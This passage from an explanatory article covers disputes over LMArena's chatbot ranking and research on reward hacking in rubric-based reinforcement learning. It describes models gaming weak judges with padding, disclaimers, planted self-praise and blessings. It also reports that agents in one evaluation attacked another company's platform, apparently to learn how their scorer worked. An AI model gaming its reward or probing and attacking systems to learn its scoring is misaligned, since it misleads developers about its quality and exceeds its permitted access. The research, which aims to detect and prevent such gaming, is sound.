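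That is true only if votes reflect quality. In the earlier model of a score, s = q + b + e, picking the top scorer favours variants that are high quality (q), benefit from errors voters share (b) or were lucky (e). Fresh votes remove only the luck. If one of Meta's 27 variants won because it flattered people, it would keep winning, and LMArena's calculation would count its whole advantage as real.

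Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference was only noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. LMArena was right, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. The gap was wider between two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

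LMArena denied having an unstated policy that favoured big companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that large companies build more models, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also pointed to rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the ranking. Those rules explain how to test an unreleased model and get the result privately, but they describe testing one model, not many at once. A small lab could therefore have read them without realising that it could enter 27 variants. LMArena promised to say explicitly that developers could test several variants, and a later version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* does.

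The two sides also disagreed about who gets Arena's data, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. LMArena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from which models are counted as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that people can download but whose developers keep other parts private, for a total of 38.6%.

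To test whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a version of Llama 3.1 rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the experiment didn't measure a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues had noted that the two rankings correlate at 98.6%, but LMArena's objection stands because that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

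LMArena didn't dispute the finding that it had quietly retired many models. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. These retirements matter because the Bradley–Terry model assumes conditions stay the same, and Arena's prompts had changed a lot. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have a score based mostly on prompts in other languages.

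### Correcting for style

In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to separate style from substance, called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the formula: length, headings, bold text and lists. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where the β's are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is how much voters reward that feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, then rescaled. Twenty extra words therefore count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

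Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer should win 56% of votes between equally strong models, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
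| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. Suppose a model beats a rival 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving a lead of 27. That is fair if the extra text is padding, but if it lists the breathing problems that mean a baby needs a doctor, the model loses credit for the most useful part of its answer.

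LMSYS acknowledged the problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials. In August 2025, Arena returned to the plain formula for its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

Style control also doesn't adjust for features that nobody has thought to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emoji count and how positive the answer sounds. A model could still gain by agreeing with users in a neutral tone.

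### The ranking in late 2026

Arena has since closed the gap in its rules that Meta used. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, requires a developer that gets a score listed shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking. If a model's votes come from anonymous testing, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025, LMArena promised a similar label only for models from developers that tested more than ten at once, with a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed.

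Arena adopted fewer of Singh and colleagues' recommendations on private testing.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers get private results, and Arena lists only public models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
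| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty in the ranking fastest | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A company can therefore still test 27 variants and publish one score. Arena also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the companies it ranks. In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it sells evaluations to AI labs, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. By June, it was reporting sales at a rate of $100 million a year. The conflict is not evidence of bias, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so that outsiders can check the calculations.

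The top scores are very close. In the last full week of November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points, and the tenth model had 1501. With a 26-point lead, the first model would beat the tenth about 54% of the time. If a developer tested ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and published only the highest-scoring one, luck alone would raise its score by more than half of that lead on average.

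Gemini 4 Carbon also doesn't seem to have been collecting new votes. It had 4,273 when IT之家 reported its first appearance and 4,255 two weeks later, at the end of November, while votes for second-placed Gemini 4 Argon rose from 20,779 to 28,856. These counts don't show how many variants Google tested or whether Carbon was lucky, but if it was, new votes had not yet corrected for that.

Arena has begun to measure more than votes. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian report on the rankings, says that Arena now extracts factual claims from answers and checks them. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by what happens while people use them, such as whether users have to correct them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an early mistake in one of these measures, which gave agents credit for fixing an error after a user pointed it out. An agent that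 made more errors therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the measure in September.

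## Written rubrics as training targets for AI

Arena's flawed measure made error-prone agents look better than they were. If a developer had trained an agent on it, the agent could have learned to make more mistakes and fix them when users complained. Developers now train models on many such measures, written as rubrics and scored by a judge model.

### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics show where an answer lost points. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, they also let developers change what training rewards by editing the criteria, and developers can update the criteria as the model changes. Chen and colleagues add that rubrics help even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, because a reward for the right answer also rewards correct answers reached through faulty steps.

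Experts write some of these rubrics. For HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, including some that subtract points for bad advice. Hiring experts is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model gets a question and a reference answer, and must label each criterion it writes as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

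Model-written rubrics can be strange. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one with 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common joint injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires each of two names for the injury to appear at least twice, and a third requires the answer to stay focused on the age range.

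The judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. The version in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

R = [Σ₊ w_k g_k + Σ₋ |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge model says the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights and earn credit when the answer avoids them. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

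Suppose the health service writes a rubric of this kind for the question about the baby's cough.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the breathing problems that mean the baby needs a doctor | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists at least three possible causes | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses clear language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites at least two sources | 3 | No | Yes |
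| Explains how to prevent coughs | 2 | No | Yes |
| Says that a baby without a fever never needs a doctor | −3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The short answer scores 11 out of 20, with 5 + 3 points for what it includes and 3 for avoiding the dangerous claim. The long answer, which is wrong, scores higher at 12 even though every verdict is right, the most important criterion has the largest weight, and the rubric has a penalty for that specific error.

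Training compares several answers to each prompt, so it needs many verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 medical prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt and about 26 criteria per rubric, or roughly 26 million verdicts. No developer could pay people for that many, so the rater is nearly always a model, and the results below apply to human raters only by analogy. A person with 26 criteria to score might skip some, or decide on a grade first and fill in the criteria afterwards, as many of the lecturers in the think-aloud study did.

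### When the judge model makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score had to come from the judges.

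Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria on which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge in medicine produced similar results. The rejected share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

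These percentages cover only new credit, so 65% doesn't mean most of the model's score was undeserved. The share can also rise just because real improvements run out. By the panel's scoring, the model trained on medicine with the weak judge improved from 0.25 to 0.38 before falling to 0.36. The clearest sign of harm is its score on HealthBench, which rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

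The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, and the strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved.

A language model sorted 53,447 rejected credits into three types of error. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name two breathing problems that need a doctor and explain why they are dangerous.

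- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of what the criterion required, such as one breathing problem with no explanation.
- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had said it, for example by reading "watch your baby closely" as a warning about breathing.
- In 29.4%, it accepted something related but different, such as a general paragraph about how babies breathe.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A single error could raise the reward for the long answer about the cough from 0.60 to 0.85, if the judge credited the answer with naming the breathing problems because it mentions breathing somewhere.

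A stronger judge reduces the problem but costs more. Yang and colleagues estimate that the strong judge in their experiments cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel's scores. The model is trained on the reward without seeing the rubric. At intervals, the researchers showed it the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and in the weak-judge runs both stopped improving midway through training. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal a bad rubric, though, because it measures only how closely the model follows the rubric used in training.

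In the same test, seeing the medical rubric raised the untrained model's score with the panel from 0.25 to 0.75, while training with the weak judge never raised the model's score above 0.38. AI agents may also look for information about how they are scored. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's platform, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

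### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect judge would still reward the long answer about the cough, because the rubric itself is flawed. To look for this second kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

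The judges without rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how much the average scores changed after training, on the medical test prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
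| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

However, the judges without rubrics had instructions to count false claims and to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it also penalises the trained model's particular faults, so the 78.4% isn't a neutral result. Practising doctors might weigh completeness against accuracy differently.

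Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. The rubrics written by HealthBench's physicians were more balanced, at 76% and 22.5%, and quality declined less with them. A rubric writer can list facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead.

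The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its success on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones, but the share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with how many of the inclusion criteria were met. This suggests the model was saying more with about the same accuracy.

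They stress that these correlations don't establish the cause. To test it, they would have to change the balance of the rubrics and retrain, which they leave for later work. They also ran each training set-up only once.

### Planting a known bias

An experiment can identify the cause of reward hacking if researchers introduce the flaw in the reward themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. They tested four features (certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself), each on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one from HealthBench.

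In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 (blessings in medical answers) and step 478 (self-praise in the instruction tasks). It tended to begin earlier when the feature that earned the bonus was already common in good answers. Ordinary training reinforced the feature along with the good answers, so the model produced it and earned the bonus more often. The same may be true of references in medical answers, since good answers often contain some.

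| Trained on HealthBench tasks with | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

This is better evidence of causation than Mahmoud and colleagues had, but only for the first kind of failure, because Wang and colleagues planted scoring errors rather than gaps in the rubric. Their bonus was also large and consistent, whereas a real judge model's biases are mixed together and may be weaker. On HealthBench, the models usually still did better than with no training, so a developer who looked only at the final score might not notice a problem.

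They also built an AI agent to find the training step where the exploitation began, using only prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the training log. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because self-praise in an answer stands out only in comparison with earlier answers that lack it.

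### Grouping criteria so that extras can't replace essentials

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes rubric gaming to the use of a weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the critical decision make up the points elsewhere. In one test, adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

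The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels all the group's points. In the cough example, one group might cover the advice (the breathing problems, clear language and avoiding the dangerous claim, worth 11 points) and another the background (causes, sources and prevention, worth 9). The short answer still gets 11/20, or 0.55. The long answer drops from 0.60 to 0.45 because it no longer gets credit for expressing dangerous advice clearly.

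Grouping also changes what is worth learning. Under the sum, clear language always adds 3/20, or 0.15. Under grouping, it adds

0.55 × P(names the breathing problems) × P(avoids the dangerous claim),

if the criteria are independent. For a model that manages the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time, that is about 0.03. For a model that manages each of them 90% of the time, it is about 0.45. The model gains little from easy criteria until it can usually meet the hard ones in the same group.

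The study trained small models on medical questions and scored them on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. These physician-agreed criteria were not used in training. A judge model, not a doctor, gave both scores.

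| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the model trained with ProRubric met both in 5,300 characters.

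The table supports the explanation more strongly than it supports ProRubric as the fix. Changing only how the verdicts were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. So incomplete rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise, are only part of the problem. But ProRubric did no better than the much simpler method of having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. In science, by contrast, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while none of the simpler methods recovered more than 3.2.

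Scores after training with ProRubric also remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still sums the groups' scores, so adding all the background material to the short answer about the cough could raise its reward from 0.55 to 1. Models trained with ProRubric wrote an average of 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Deleting the most important recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

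Training the model to imitate the example answers supplied with the same dataset, without any reward, worked better in medicine. It brought appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about the same level as ProRubric. But it weakened the model elsewhere. An 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on graduate-level science questions, while ProRubric gained 7.

The weighted sum doesn't always do harm. In writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model. In science, the same judges disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Their disagreement is a reason for caution about any verdict from a judge without a rubric, including the panel's verdict against Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model, although all three panel members agreed on the direction.

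### Dropping criteria at random

A model can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random share of the criteria at each step, typically 30% or 50%. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

Since a model in training doesn't dislike risk, as the writers in Ederer and colleagues' model of opacity did, any benefit must come about differently. Dropping criteria leaves the direction of the average reward signal unchanged but adds noise, with a variance of

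f(1 − f) Σ w_k² d_k²,

where f is the share dropped and d_k is the difference between an answer's result on criterion k and the average result for that prompt. If an answer leads its rivals because of one criterion with a weight of 5, the noise has five times the variance it would have if the lead came from five criteria with a weight of 1 each. Noise slows learning, so the model should learn one-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

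Their scores come from a stronger judge on prompts outside the training data and are averaged over the late stage of training, when exploitation was worst.

| Model size and subject | Nothing dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
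| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and left the models' best scores during training about the same. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points after its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. A developer could have got most of the benefit without dropping any criteria by stopping training at the peak, but would have needed the stronger judge to tell when the peak had come.

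Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. In medicine, removing 60% of them made the largest model perform slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones also made results worse (27.0).

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points from removing similar criteria together.

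Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and scores varied by about 3 points in the one setting that was repeated. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, and the second score is no better than with nothing dropped. The 2.8-point gain from removing similar criteria together comes from the second pair of runs. In the first pair, that version scored 1.1 points lower. The gains of about 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance, but those of 1 to 3 points in medicine could easily be noise.

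### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model checks that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, so an answer that says Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

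A rubric's accuracy was measured as how often it gave the higher score to the answer known to be the better of a pair. Repaired rubrics averaged 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics had hardly more criteria than before, so the improvement came from better criteria, not longer lists. Both parts of the attack mattered. When the attacking model described possible faults without writing an actual answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, perhaps because some of the repairs penalised good answers for imaginary faults.

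Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. Most margins were small, such as 78.7 against 78.0 on one general test. The repaired rubrics led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, so longer answers don't seem to explain the gains. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues call these results only indirect evidence that models exploited the rubrics less. They also didn't test whether quality held up over longer training, which is when the models in the other studies got worse.

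The method requires many extra model calls for each rubric, and it depends on the checking model. If that model classifies a good answer as bad, the repaired rubric will lead its users to penalise that answer. The attacking model can also reveal only the faults it produces in its own answers, and a model in training may produce others over millions of answers. In the cough example, an attack would probably produce an answer that buries the warning about breathing under several paragraphs on vitamins, but it might miss a wrong dose of medicine if the checking model didn't detect the error.

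*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't answer, where an honest answer has to say so. On 45 of these tasks, chosen for their difficulty, even the best model's rubrics rewarded an exploitative answer 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed a written statement of which claims the evidence allowed never rewarded one. The exact rates depend on how the checker is configured. Changing only its configuration gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for one model's rubrics, so a developer can compare two rubric-writing models only if the same checker scored both.
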